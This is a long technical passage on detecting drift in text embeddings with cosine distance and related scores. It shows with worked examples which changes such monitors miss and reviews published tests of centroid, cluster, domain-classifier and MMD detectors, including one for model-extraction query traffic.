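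Linguists who study how words change meaning face the same problem with spread. In *Unsupervised Semantic Variation Prediction using the Distribution of Sibling Embeddings*, Aida and Bollegala (2023) compare "gay", which lost its older meaning of "happy", with "cell", which gained the meaning of a mobile phone and kept its prison and biology meanings. In their plot of BERT vectors from two periods, the average for "gay" moves a long way, while the vectors for "cell" spread out around an average that hardly moves. The plot only illustrates the problem, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two may distort distances. Their better evidence is a benchmark of 37 English words that people had rated for change in meaning. Scores based on the mean and variance of a word's vectors consistently matched the ratings better than scores based on the mean alone.

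The shop can already track spread using the length of the stored average unit vector. The length is 1 if all the vectors are identical, 0.707 for two vectors at right angles and 0 for two opposite ones. Nagata, Takamura and colleagues (2023) use this length in *Contextualized Word Vector-based Methods for Discovering Semantic Differences* to find words with a wider range of uses in one collection of texts than in another. In essays by learners of English, 87% of the uses of "course" were in the phrase "of course", against 63% in essays by native speakers, and the learners' average vector for the word was longer.

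This measure also reacts to noise. Nagata and colleagues found that transcription errors in nineteenth-century texts, such as "whore" for "where", made words look more varied than they were. At the shop, garbled messages could have the same effect as a new topic. In the four-topic example, the length doesn't help because it is 0.866 in both periods.

### A few changed messages among many

Suppose all the March messages have the vector (1, 0), and this week 2% of them have turned to a right angle, (0, 1). The new average is (0.98, 0.02), and its cosine with (1, 0) is

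$$\frac{0.98}{\sqrt{0.98^2+0.02^2}}\approx 0.9998$$

The centroid distance is therefore about 0.0002. For a small share *f* of such messages, it is roughly *f*²/2, so halving the share cuts the distance to a quarter. Mean pairwise distance is 0.02, a hundred times larger, because it grows in proportion to *f* rather than *f*².

Whether 0.0002 is too small to notice depends on how much the score varies by chance. It doesn't vary in this artificial example because the March messages are identical. For a random sample of *m* real messages, the expected squared error of the average is (1 − ‖**a**‖²)/*m*. If the mean pairwise distance within March is 0.4, as in the previous section, then ‖**a**‖² is 0.6, and a week with 200 messages would have a centroid distance of about 0.0017 by chance. If 2% of that week's messages were near-copies of each other, with embeddings at right angles to the March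 average, they would contribute about 0.00035, a fifth of the distance due to chance.

With 2,000 messages, the contribution from chance falls to about 0.00017, half that of the drift, so a well-calibrated monitor might detect the drift. The mean pairwise distance would rise from 0.4 to 0.412, which is easier to see on a chart but would still have to stand out from the ordinary weekly variation in how typical the messages are. Topics that resemble the shop's usual messages would move both scores less.

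Scoring messages one by one avoids most of the dilution. In the first version of the example, 40 of the 2,000 messages are at distance 1 from the March centroid and the rest are at 0. An engineer who counts outliers or reads the 50 most distant messages will find them. Averaging the individual scores brings the dilution back, because the mean is again 0.02. Averaging has the same effect on paired distance. If the representations of 4 out of 200 fixed prompts end up at right angles to their old ones after an update and the rest don't change, the average distance is 0.02 but the largest is 1.

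Detectors in other fields also have trouble with small groups. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) compares DriftInspector, which searches for drift within subgroups, with general detectors that monitor the data as a whole. All of them were nearly perfect when the affected group made up about 10% of the data or more, but the general detectors often missed smaller groups. On a set of face photographs, two of the general detectors missed fewer cases than DriftInspector but raised many more false alarms. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) adds noise to a subgroup of a chosen size in artificial data and reaches a similar conclusion about common detectors. Neither study tests cosine scores, so the 10% figure can't be used to predict what the shop's monitor will detect, but both show that dilution is also a problem for methods that don't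 compare centroids.

### Groups that move in opposite directions

The four-topic example can also describe two groups of customers. Suppose private customers wrote about refunds in March and now write about gift cards, while trade customers switched from writing about deliveries to writing about garden furniture. The private customers' vectors have moved by (0, −0.5, 0.5) and the trade customers' by (0, 0.5, −0.5). The groups are the same size, so the two movements cancel in the overall average.

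If only the private customers had changed, the average would be (0.866, −0.25, 0.25) and the centroid distance would be 0.074. When the trade customers change as well, the distance goes back to 0. A score that falls after an alarm can therefore mean that more customers have changed, rather than that things are returning to normal. Mean pairwise distance is 0.25 throughout, since all of these shifts are at right angles to the March average.

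Shifts in groups of unequal size cancel exactly only if the groups' movements, each multiplied by that group's share of the messages, add up to zero. If trade customers sent 20% of the messages and private customers sent the rest, the trade customers' vectors would have to move four times as far in the opposite direction. Exact cancellation should be rare, but partial cancellation also lowers the score.

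The shop can deal with this by keeping a separate March centroid for each group. In the example, both groups then score 0.25. This works only if the engineers record who sent each message and the change happens to differ between the groups they chose. Each average also covers fewer messages, which makes the scores noisier.

Computing a separate centroid for each customer group would also detect a swap of topics between groups. Suppose private customers used to ask about refunds and trade customers about deliveries, and the two groups swap topics. The shop still receives the same mixture of messages, so no test that compares only the combined vectors from before and after the swap can detect it, whichever distance it uses.

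*Monitoring Input Drift When Your Inputs Aren't Tabular*, a practitioner's blog post, lists cancelling groups, symmetric splits and changes in spread as the three shifts that centroid monitoring misses. It argues that a centroid is still good enough when texts form tight clusters that vary in only a few directions. Its figures come from retrieval, where accuracy ranged from 0.487 to 0.942 across six collections of text when one average vector stood in for each cluster. These results are a reasonable measure of how much information an average loses, but none of them tests drift detection. Tight clusters also don't prevent changes from cancelling between clusters. In the four-topic example, each topic is a perfectly tight cluster, and the overall centroid still misses the change.

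### Vector length

Cosine distance doesn't depend on vector length, so doubling the length of every vector without changing its direction leaves all the cosine scores unchanged, including the paired distance.

A cosine monitor can sometimes detect a change in vector length if the engineers average the vectors without scaling them first. For example, if the March refund vectors double in length and the delivery vectors stay the same, the plain average moves from (0.866, 0, 0) to (1.299, 0.25, 0). This turns it by about 11 degrees and gives a centroid distance of 0.018. The engineers could easily mistake this for a rise in the number of refund messages, which would also turn the average towards refunds.

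Cosine distance misses changes in a vector's length when its direction stays the same. Many encoders scale their output to length 1, so there are no length changes to monitor, but activations inside a model vary in length. Engineers who monitor activations can record the average length alongside the cosine score, or use Euclidean distance for the paired comparison. If the same texts produce activations of a different length, the model's internal representations have changed, but that doesn't necessarily mean its answers have become worse.

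### Fixed texts that exchange places

Suppose the shop has 200 fixed prompts, 100 about refunds and 100 about deliveries, and runs them through its encoder before and after an update. The update swaps the positions of the two groups. Software that uses these vectors to route messages will now send refund requests to the delivery team.

The set of 200 vectors is the same as before, so the centroid distance is 0 and the mean pairwise distance is unchanged. Each new vector matches an old one, so its distance to the closest example is also 0. As with the customers who exchanged topics, a better two-sample test wouldn't help, because the samples are identical without their labels.

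Paired distance uses the labels, so the engineers need a record of which text each old vector belongs to. The cosine between the two positions is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the paired distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This score covers only the prompts the engineers chose. If the update had moved only messages about gift cards and the set contained none, the paired distance would be 0.

### The changes compared

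The table shows how much each score changes from its value without drift. The March vectors are the refund and delivery vectors in every row except the one with 2% of messages, where all the March vectors are identical. The columns for single messages show averages over the current sample, and the hand-picked examples are the March vectors. The last column shows what the paired distance would be if a model update had caused the same shift in the vectors of fixed texts. If only the customers had changed, it would be 0 in every row.

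| Change | Centroid distance | Mean pairwise distance | Message to March centroid | Message to closest example | Paired distance on fixed texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two new topics replace two old ones, or two groups move in opposite directions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spread widens from 30 to 60 degrees | 0 | 0.317 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| One of two topics disappears | 0.134 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
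| 2% of messages turn to a right angle | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two groups or two sets of texts exchange places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All vectors double in length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the vectors double in length | 0.018 without scaling, 0 with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

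## When does a cosine score move for reasons other than meaning?

The same two messages can be 0.1 apart in one encoder and 0.5 apart in another, so a cosine distance means little until the engineers know how the encoder arranges its vectors. The score can also rise while customers are still writing about the same things, for instance because the shop's app has started adding a footer to every message.

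### A component that all vectors share

In many models, all vectors share a large component regardless of the text's topic, so they point in similar directions. This is called anisotropy. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) credits Ethayarajh with showing in 2019 that the vectors of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone.

Suppose an encoder turns a refund message into (3, 1, 0) and a delivery message into (3, 0, 1). The first entry is 3 for every message, and only the other two depend on the topic. The cosine similarity is 0.9, so the cosine distance is 0.1. Removing the first entry would leave (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a distance of 1. If the encoder's shared entry were 1 instead of 3, the distance between the same two messages would be 0.5.

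More generally, let *s* be the length of the shared component and *u* the length of each text's own part, and suppose the two are at right angles. The cosine distance between two texts is then

$$d = \frac{u^2}{s^2+u^2}\; d_{\text{own}}$$

where *d*-own is the cosine distance between their own parts. For two unrelated texts *d*-own is about 1, so the fraction is roughly the distance between two random texts. All other distances shrink in the same proportion.

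Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts in 19 encoders. It was 0.996 in GPT-2, 0.696 in E5-large and 0.016 in all-mpnet-base, or distances of 0.004, 0.304 and 0.984. If the formula held exactly, no two texts in GPT-2 could be more than 0.008 apart, so an alarm set at 0.05 would never go off. In all-mpnet-base, 0.05 is about a twentieth of the average distance between unrelated texts. Rounding also becomes a problem when cosines are as high as GPT-2's, because in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart.

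E5-large's cosines lie between about 0.7 and 1.0 because it was trained with a temperature of only 0.01, according to its documentation, Hugging Face's *e5 large*. The temperature is the number that contrastive learning divides each cosine by before taking an exponential. In a discussion of the model, Hugging Face's *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, one of its developers gives 0.05 as the default in a popular family of encoders. A text whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 7 times as much weight at a temperature of 0.05 and about 22,000 times as much at 0.01, so at the lower temperature small gaps already satisfy the training objective.

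In the Hugging Face thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user found a cosine of 0.79 between "armadillo" and "read" and 0.85 between "beautiful" and "wound". Someone replied that only the order of the scores matters, which is true for search. But a drift monitor compares the score itself with a threshold, so the threshold has to be set using scores from the same encoder.

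With such a threshold, compression alone does little harm. If all distances shrink by the same factor, so do the drift and the chance variation, and a permutation test gives the same p-value. Compression becomes a problem when engineers copy a threshold from a tutorial, compare scores from two encoders, or change encoders and keep the old threshold.

A change in the shared component moves the score. Suppose the app's new footer changes the fourth entry of every vector from 0 to 1.5. If half the messages are about refunds and half about deliveries, the average moves from (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0) to (3, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5). The centroid distance is 0.10, as large as the distance between a refund message and a delivery message, although no customer has changed topic.

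### Subtracting the average

The usual remedy is to subtract the average vector from every vector, which is called centring. In the first encoder above, subtracting the shared (3, 0, 0) restores the distance of 1 between refunds and deliveries.

*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of 58 years of transportation research, shows the effect on real embeddings. The median cosine between two papers in its collection was 0.833. It fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the mean, removed the direction with the most variance and put all the entries on the same scale. Subtracting the mean probably accounts for most of the fall, because the dot products of centred vectors always average zero over all pairs. The study instead calls removing the direction the decisive step, which seems doubtful.

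The average that the engineers subtract affects which changes the score can detect. If they subtract March's average from the March messages and this week's average from this week's messages, the footer no longer affects the score, but neither does a real change in the average topic.

Subtracting the March average from both samples also turns the March centroid into the zero vector, which has no direction, so the centroid distance is undefined. Mean pairwise distance stays close to 1 whatever customers write, because one of the two averages it depends on is now nearly zero. The engineers can instead use the length of this week's centred average, which equals the straight-line distance between the two original centroids. Or they can subtract the average of a large, unrelated collection of texts instead of the March average, which leaves both centroids with a usable direction.

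Stronger corrections carry more risk. Whitening rescales the vectors until they vary equally in every direction. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) whitened the activations of a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their variance had ranged from about 0.015 in the weakest direction to 36.6 in the strongest, so whitening magnified the weakest direction, and any noise in it, about 49 times relative to the strongest. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that how evenly the vectors should vary across directions may depend on the task.

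### A few dominant dimensions

Centring doesn't help when an entry varies widely between texts for reasons unrelated to topic. Suppose the first entry is 6 for messages from the shop's app and −6 for emails, while the other two entries are (3, 0) for refunds and (0, 3) for deliveries. The cosine distance between a refund message from the app, (6, 3, 0), and a refund email, (−6, 3, 0), is 1.6. The distance between a refund message and a delivery message that both come from the app is only 0.2. If half the messages come from the app and half by email, the first entry already averages zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change it.

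A monitor on these vectors mostly tracks the app's share of the messages. A rise in that share from 50% to 60% produces a centroid distance of 0.13, about seven times the 0.019 produced by the same rise in the share of refunds.

Dimensions of this kind exist in real models. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* cites a 2021 paper by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine in language models. Parupudi investigates when this matters enough to prefer another measure, comparing 19 ways of scoring the similarity of two vectors on the same 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Some datasets have graded similarity ratings, and others record only whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether one implies the other. Parupudi uses a rank correlation to score how closely each measure's ordering of the pairs matches the labels.

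For each encoder, Parupudi calculates the share of the total variance that falls on the single most variable entry. Nine encoders have a share above 1%, and the study calls them crowded. The other ten count as well spread. This share and the average cosine of random pairs can disagree:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in one entry |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
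| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large has a larger shared component than Qwen2.5-7B, but no single entry dominates the differences between its texts. Parupudi's results suggest that such dominance matters more than the size of the shared component. On the well-spread encoders, the best alternative improved on cosine by an average of 0.001, which is indistinguishable from chance. On the crowded ones, it improved the correlation by 0.055, from 0.324. One measure achieved nearly all of that gain by replacing the entries of each vector with their ranks, so that a giant entry counts only as the largest. Across the encoders, the gain over cosine had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in one entry, but only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs.

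Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information. Applying the correction by default would therefore make a well-spread encoder slightly worse.

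This evidence comes from a single-author preprint, the texts are short and mostly English, and the 0.95 falls to 0.91 without GPT-2. The experiments also test how well a measure ranks pairs of sentences, not whether it detects drift. A measure could rank pairs badly and still detect a large change in the average. But the diagnostic takes little compute, and it is most useful to engineers who average the activations of a generative model instead of using an encoder built for similarity, because most of the crowded encoders were plain language models. These engineers should still measure the share directly, since E5-Mistral is crowded despite being trained for comparison by cosine, and multilingual BERT is well spread without that training.

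### Common words

Word frequency also affects cosine distance. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had marked whether the word had the same meaning in both. Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word and counted the meanings as the same if the cosine exceeded 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on their training data.

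For the most frequent words in BERT's training data, the experts judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, while the cosine rule classified 25% that way. Frequent words had lower cosines even after the team controlled for the number of meanings a word has and for differences in its form. This is probably because BERT spreads the vectors of common words more widely. In a sample of 39,621 words, the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing the vectors for ten uses of a word had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

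This affects Chang and colleagues' word-by-word score, described earlier. "Return" will probably have a higher mean pairwise distance than "gazebo" even when neither has changed its meaning, so each word needs its own baseline. A simple correction for frequency may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a model that predicts human similarity ratings from cosines, the share of variation it explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. They studied single words in an early model, and the frequency effect could be weaker or absent in current encoders that represent whole texts.

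### Rescaling that leaves the predictions unchanged

More fundamentally, *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that some training objectives don't determine the cosines at all. Its example is a linear recommender system, which gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two vectors.

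Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predicted interests are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (⅔, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8.

In matrix form, the table *X* records which users chose which items, and the model approximates it by *XAB*ᵀ. The rows of *B* are the item vectors and the rows of *XA* are the user vectors. For any diagonal matrix *D* without zeros on its diagonal,

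$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{\top} = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^{\top} = AB^{\top}$$

so the rescaled vectors make exactly the same predictions. Whether training settles on one scale depends on the penalty it uses to keep the numbers small. A penalty on the product *AB*ᵀ is the same for every *D*, so all the rescaled versions are equally good solutions, with different cosines. In the extreme case of as many dimensions as items, one permitted choice of *D* makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. A penalty on the user vectors and item vectors separately does fix the scale. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity.

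The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different penalties, but they don't test any. Cain extends the argument to a layer inside a trained network. If the next step is linear, one can multiply the layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the following weights. Cain did this in the digit network and in a small image classifier. The predictions all stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by an average of 0.133 in the first network and 0.050 in the second.

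The transformation also changed the lists of ten nearest neighbours, so it affects methods that compare neighbours too. Cain reports an average overlap of 0.72 in both networks and says that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed in the first. The true figure is probably about 16%, because the overlap measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number on either list. These experiments show that such a change is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. Cain inserted the matrices by hand, the networks were small, and the normalisation layers of a language model may leave less room for such transformations.

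Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective is at fault, not cosine. If training forces every vector to length 1, the vectors usually can't be rescaled without breaking that constraint. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because rescaling dimensions can change cosines even when every vector keeps length 1. For example, if four items sit at (±0.707, ±0.707), multiplying their first entries by √1.5 and their second entries by √0.5 leaves all four lengths at 1 but raises the cosine between two of them from 0 to 0.5. This works only because the items are placed so regularly. It should practically never happen with thousands of varied texts, so Bouhsine's reply is convincing for encoders trained on the cosine, such as EmbeddingGemma.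 The reply doesn't cover activations from inside a generative model or encoders trained on plain dot products. It also doesn't rule out dominant dimensions, as E5-Mistral shows.

A frozen encoder's scale is fixed, so it can't cause a false alarm by itself. It does affect which changes the monitor detects easily, because a stretched direction counts for more in the cosine. Retraining may change the scale, and then the cosines between the shop's fixed prompts can change even if the model makes the same predictions.

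### Rotated and reversed vectors

Suppose a model update rotates every vector by 90 degrees. A refund prompt moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a delivery prompt moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two prompts is 0.6 before and after, and each prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours. But each new vector is at a right angle to its old one, so the cosine distance between them is 1, the value expected for unrelated vectors.

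Retraining a model from scratch could realistically rotate its representations. Both objectives that Steck and colleagues study allow any rotation of the solution, and nothing in the data favours one rotation over another.

Whether a rotation matters depends on how the vectors are used. A search index that holds old vectors will return irrelevant results for new queries, so a drift alarm is justified. If the company rebuilds the index from the new vectors, searches give the same results as before. The swap of refund and delivery prompts in the previous section reflected the old arrangement, so it also preserved every distance between texts. A later section covers measures that ignore rotations and reflections.

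Training can move vectors a long way without harming performance. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image-recognition network on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five kinds of image. To prevent forgetting, they used replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training. After each task, they ran the same first-task images through the network and compared the activations with those from earlier checkpoints.

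The cosine between two activations of the same image fell steadily as the number of tasks between the checkpoints grew, yet the network still performed well on the first task. The similarities between different images within each checkpoint were much more stable. Si and Qin found a similar pattern in a recurrent network that learned 18 simple cognitive tasks. Its accuracy was at least 95% in almost every test of an earlier task, while the correlation between its old and new activations fell to 0.59 over the longest interval.

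A low paired distance could also accompany poor performance. When Si and Qin strongly penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, the image network's activations hardly moved, but it learned the later tasks poorly. They also modified the replay method to penalise movement in the first task's activations, and the stronger this penalty was, the worse the network did on new tasks. These experiments show that a large paired distance is compatible with good performance, but they don't show that the movement was a pure rotation, and neither network was a language model.

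Some vectors have no meaningful sign. The direction in which a set of messages varies most is an example, because a line has two ends and software may return either. Tozzi (2026), in *Fubini-Study geometry of representation drift in high-dimensional data*, proposes to measure drift in such directions with the Fubini–Study distance, which is the angle between two vectors regardless of sign:

$$d_{\text{FS}}(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\arccos\left(\frac{|\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b|}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}\right)$$

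Tozzi tracked the main direction of variation across 32 overlapping batches of digit images. The ordinary angles between successive directions added up to 51.15 radians, and the Fubini–Study distances to 14.72. The totals differ because the direction's sign flipped 17 times, which Fubini–Study distance ignores. Each flip added an average of 2.14 radians to the ordinary total, less than the nearly π (3.14) that Tozzi reports, because the direction also turned by about 29 degrees at a typical flip.

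The Fubini–Study distance is useful for monitoring directions of variation. It is a poor choice for the embeddings themselves because their sign carries information, and it gives two opposite embeddings a distance of 0.

### Extra text in the prompt

Adding text to a prompt also changes activations, even if the text is useless. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on labelling online comments as toxic, threatening and so on. They improved its performance with three methods that don't change its weights: GEPA, which rewrites the instruction in ordinary language; prompt tuning, which adds learned vectors to the input; and prefix tuning, which adds them to every layer. As a control, they padded the original prompt to a matching length without optimising it for the task.

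The padding made performance worse, but it had many of the same effects on the activations as the useful changes. An engineer could not use these effects to tell that the model had improved. In an early layer, a shift common to all comments made up about 95% of the movement with padding, measured by squared length, and 96% to 98% with the three methods. In a later layer, the rest of the movement was spread over about 500 dimensions with padding and between 476 and 573 with the three methods. Padding also lowered the accuracy of simple classifiers trained to predict the labels from the original activations.

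The cosine distances from the original activations in the later layer did differ. The table gives them before and after the researchers subtracted each condition's own average:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on performance | Distance before centring | Distance after centring |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Padding | Worse | 0.039 | 0.155 |
| Instruction rewritten by GEPA | Better | 0.098 | 0.298 |
| Prompt tuning | Better | 0.170 | 0.527 |
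| Prefix tuning | Better | 0.503 | 0.845 |

Centring kept the distances in the same order but changed their ratios. Prefix tuning moved the activations 13 times as far as padding did before centring, and about 5 times as far afterwards. The only harmful change produced the smallest distance, so a threshold between 0.039 and 0.098 would have flagged all three improvements and missed the harmful change. The experiment covers one small model and one task, and a different kind of padding might have moved the activations further.

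A company that monitors its model's activations can run the same control. If it lengthens the standing instructions and the paired distance rises to 0.1, it can pad the old instructions to the new length with neutral text and measure again. A distance of 0.09 for the padded version would suggest most of the change came from the extra length.

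## How well have cosine monitors performed in tests?

Cosine scores have been very accurate in some published tests, but those tests often used resources we wouldn't have, such as an encoder fine-tuned on labelled examples or a clean copy of every suspicious text. With an ordinary encoder, cosine distance did little better than chance at predicting which texts a classifier would get wrong. Some of the test sets are tiny, and several of the researchers work for companies that make monitoring software.

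### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

In 2023, Chang and colleagues tested whether drift scores can predict when a model will fail. They used the RoBERTa classifiers described earlier, which were fine-tuned to judge either whether a product review was positive or how two sentences relate logically. They scored each test text by its mean cosine distance to all the training texts, as the SageMaker monitor does. They then fitted a logistic regression that used this distance to estimate the probability that the classifier was right. They fitted it only on texts of the same kind as the training data and tested it on other kinds.

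They took the vectors from either the original RoBERTa or the fine-tuned classifier. They compared both cosine scores with a combination of three measures of their own: how rare a text's content words are in the training data, how unusual its grammar is, and the word-by-word score described earlier.

The table shows results on the new kinds of text. Here, AUC measures how well a method tells correctly classified texts from misclassified ones, and 0.5 again means chance. The last three columns show the error in predicting the classifier's overall accuracy, as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy doesn't change.

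| Drift score | AUC, other products | AUC, later years | AUC, inference | Error, other products | Error, later years | Error, inference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cosine, original RoBERTa | 0.558 | 0.559 | 0.508 | 94% | 92% | 108% |
| Cosine, fine-tuned classifier | 0.822 | 0.834 | 0.683 | 82% | 237% | 142% |
| Three measures combined | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.531 | 52% | 85% | 81% |

The fine-tuned vectors were by far the best at picking out individual mistakes, but they predicted overall accuracy poorly. For example, one classifier's accuracy fell from 87.9% on telephone transcripts to 84.1% on fiction. The prediction from the fine-tuned vectors was off by 7.2 percentage points, almost twice the actual drop, while the three measures were off by 0.9 points.

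Our shop rents its model and can't read the fine-tuned vectors, so the first row is closest to its situation. Even that row may overstate how well a monitor would work for the shop. Chang and colleagues point out that the classifier started out as the same RoBERTa that supplied the vectors, whereas the shop's encoder is unrelated to its assistant.

The errors of 237% and 142% are relative to the error from assuming no change, which equals the actual change in accuracy and was small. The reported averages and spreads imply that this baseline error was typically about 0.6 percentage points for later years, so 237% is about 1.4 points. Changes this small also make it hard for any drift score to prove useful.

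The regression learns from labelled data whether a large distance predicts a correct or an incorrect classification, so a high AUC doesn't show that the most distant texts are the ones the classifier gets wrong. A monitor that raises an alarm only for large distances relies on the fixed assumption that they predict errors.

Most of the team worked at AWS, which sold the monitor that uses this score. The results don't obviously favour AWS's product, but the three measures that beat it on overall accuracy were the team's own.

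### Counting messages by cluster

The clustering method of Gupta and colleagues, also from 2023, counts how many messages fall into each region of the vector space. It first applies k-means, an algorithm that divides the reference vectors into *k* clusters, each with its own centroid, and records the share of messages in each cluster. It then assigns every new message to the nearest of these centroids and records the shares again. The drift score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old shares *p* and the new shares *q*:

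$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the score is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the two samples have no clusters in common.

Suppose the shop has one cluster for refunds and one for deliveries, each with half the March messages. If refunds rise to 80% of messages, the score is 0.073. If the delivery messages disappear, the score is 0.311, but mean pairwise distance can fail to detect the loss.

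The method can still miss new topics. In the earlier example, gift cards and garden furniture replaced refunds and deliveries. Both new topics are equally far from the two old centroids, so small random differences determine which cluster each message is assigned to. About half go to each cluster, so the score stays near 0. The engineers could fix this by adding a category for messages that are far from every centroid.

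Gupta and colleagues tested the method on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. For the posts and comments, they created drift by changing the share of known categories, the kind of change cluster counts detect best. For the food reviews, they compared 2006 and 2007 with later years.

The tests covered six ways of turning text into vectors. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models responded well to drift, Word2Vec (an older method that gives each word one fixed vector) responded poorly, and BERT was inconsistent. Using more than about 10 clusters or 256 entries per vector added little sensitivity.

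These experiments compare only encoders and include no cosine score, so they can't show that clustering is better than cosine distance. They also don't measure false alarms, and an encoder that responds more strongly to drift could also respond more strongly to chance variation. Four of the five authors worked at Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring platform that uses the clustering method.

Clusters do make an alarm easier to investigate than a centroid distance, which doesn't break the data into groups. Fiddler's customers wanted to know why a score had risen, so the company added sample texts and distinctive words for each cluster. At the design platform mentioned earlier, the clusters helped engineers find the cause of the drift among 1.3 million search queries.

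### Training a classifier to tell old from new

Another alternative to cosine distance is a domain classifier, a model trained to distinguish old texts from new ones. The engineers label the March vectors 0 and this week's vectors 1, train the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. If it can't distinguish the two periods, its AUC will be about 0.5. A higher AUC means the messages have changed in some way.

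If a share *f* of this week's messages is about an entirely new topic, and the other messages are indistinguishable from March, even a perfect classifier can only reach

$$\mathrm{AUC}=f+\frac{1-f}{2}=0.5+\frac{f}{2}$$

Evidently AI suggests an AUC of 0.55 as a possible threshold. Under these assumptions, a new topic would have to make up 10% of the messages to reach it. At 2%, the AUC would be 0.51, and the shop would need large samples and a statistical test to distinguish that from chance.

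The type of classifier also matters. In the example with four topics, a logistic regression would not detect the change, because the average vector is the same in both periods and no weighted sum of the entries separates the periods. A decision tree or another non-linear classifier could tell the topics apart.

Evidently AI compared the domain classifier with four other scores: the cosine distance between centroids, the straight-line distance between centroids, the share of vector entries whose values had shifted, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which a later section explains. It tested all five on Wikipedia comments, news articles and food reviews, encoded with BERT or the older FastText, and gradually added more texts from one known class, such as toxic comments. It repeated each test after compressing the vectors to 30 numbers.

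They recommend the classifier as the default because its results were consistent across encoders, with and without compression, and its score is easy to interpret. The share of shifted entries ranked second overall but barely changed on the food reviews, where neutral and positive reviews overlap. Cosine distance also performed worse on the food reviews than on the other texts.

This is weak evidence for ranking the methods. Evidently AI plotted each score against the amount of added text, which doesn't show how often each method would detect drift at the same false alarm rate. The company says the comparison is not academic research. It sells a monitoring service, but its free software includes all five methods, so it had no obvious reason to favour one.

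All three comparisons rely on encoders that newer ones have since overtaken, so the figures may not apply to a monitor built today.

### Windows of traffic

A more recent test concerns model extraction, in which someone sends a rented model thousands of queries to train a copy of it. Because the individual queries often look ordinary, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) examines them in windows of 1,500.

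Their detector embeds the queries, uses MMD to compare each window with 20 random samples of trusted traffic, and averages the 20 results to score the window. To set the threshold, they compare trusted samples with each other 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile, which requires no examples of extraction.

The detector was tested on 14 combinations of ordinary and extraction queries, and six other detectors were adapted to the same task. The table shows three of the seven. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the average, adjusted for how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. PRADA checks whether the distances between queries follow their usual pattern.

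| Detector | False alarms | Detected at 5% extraction queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
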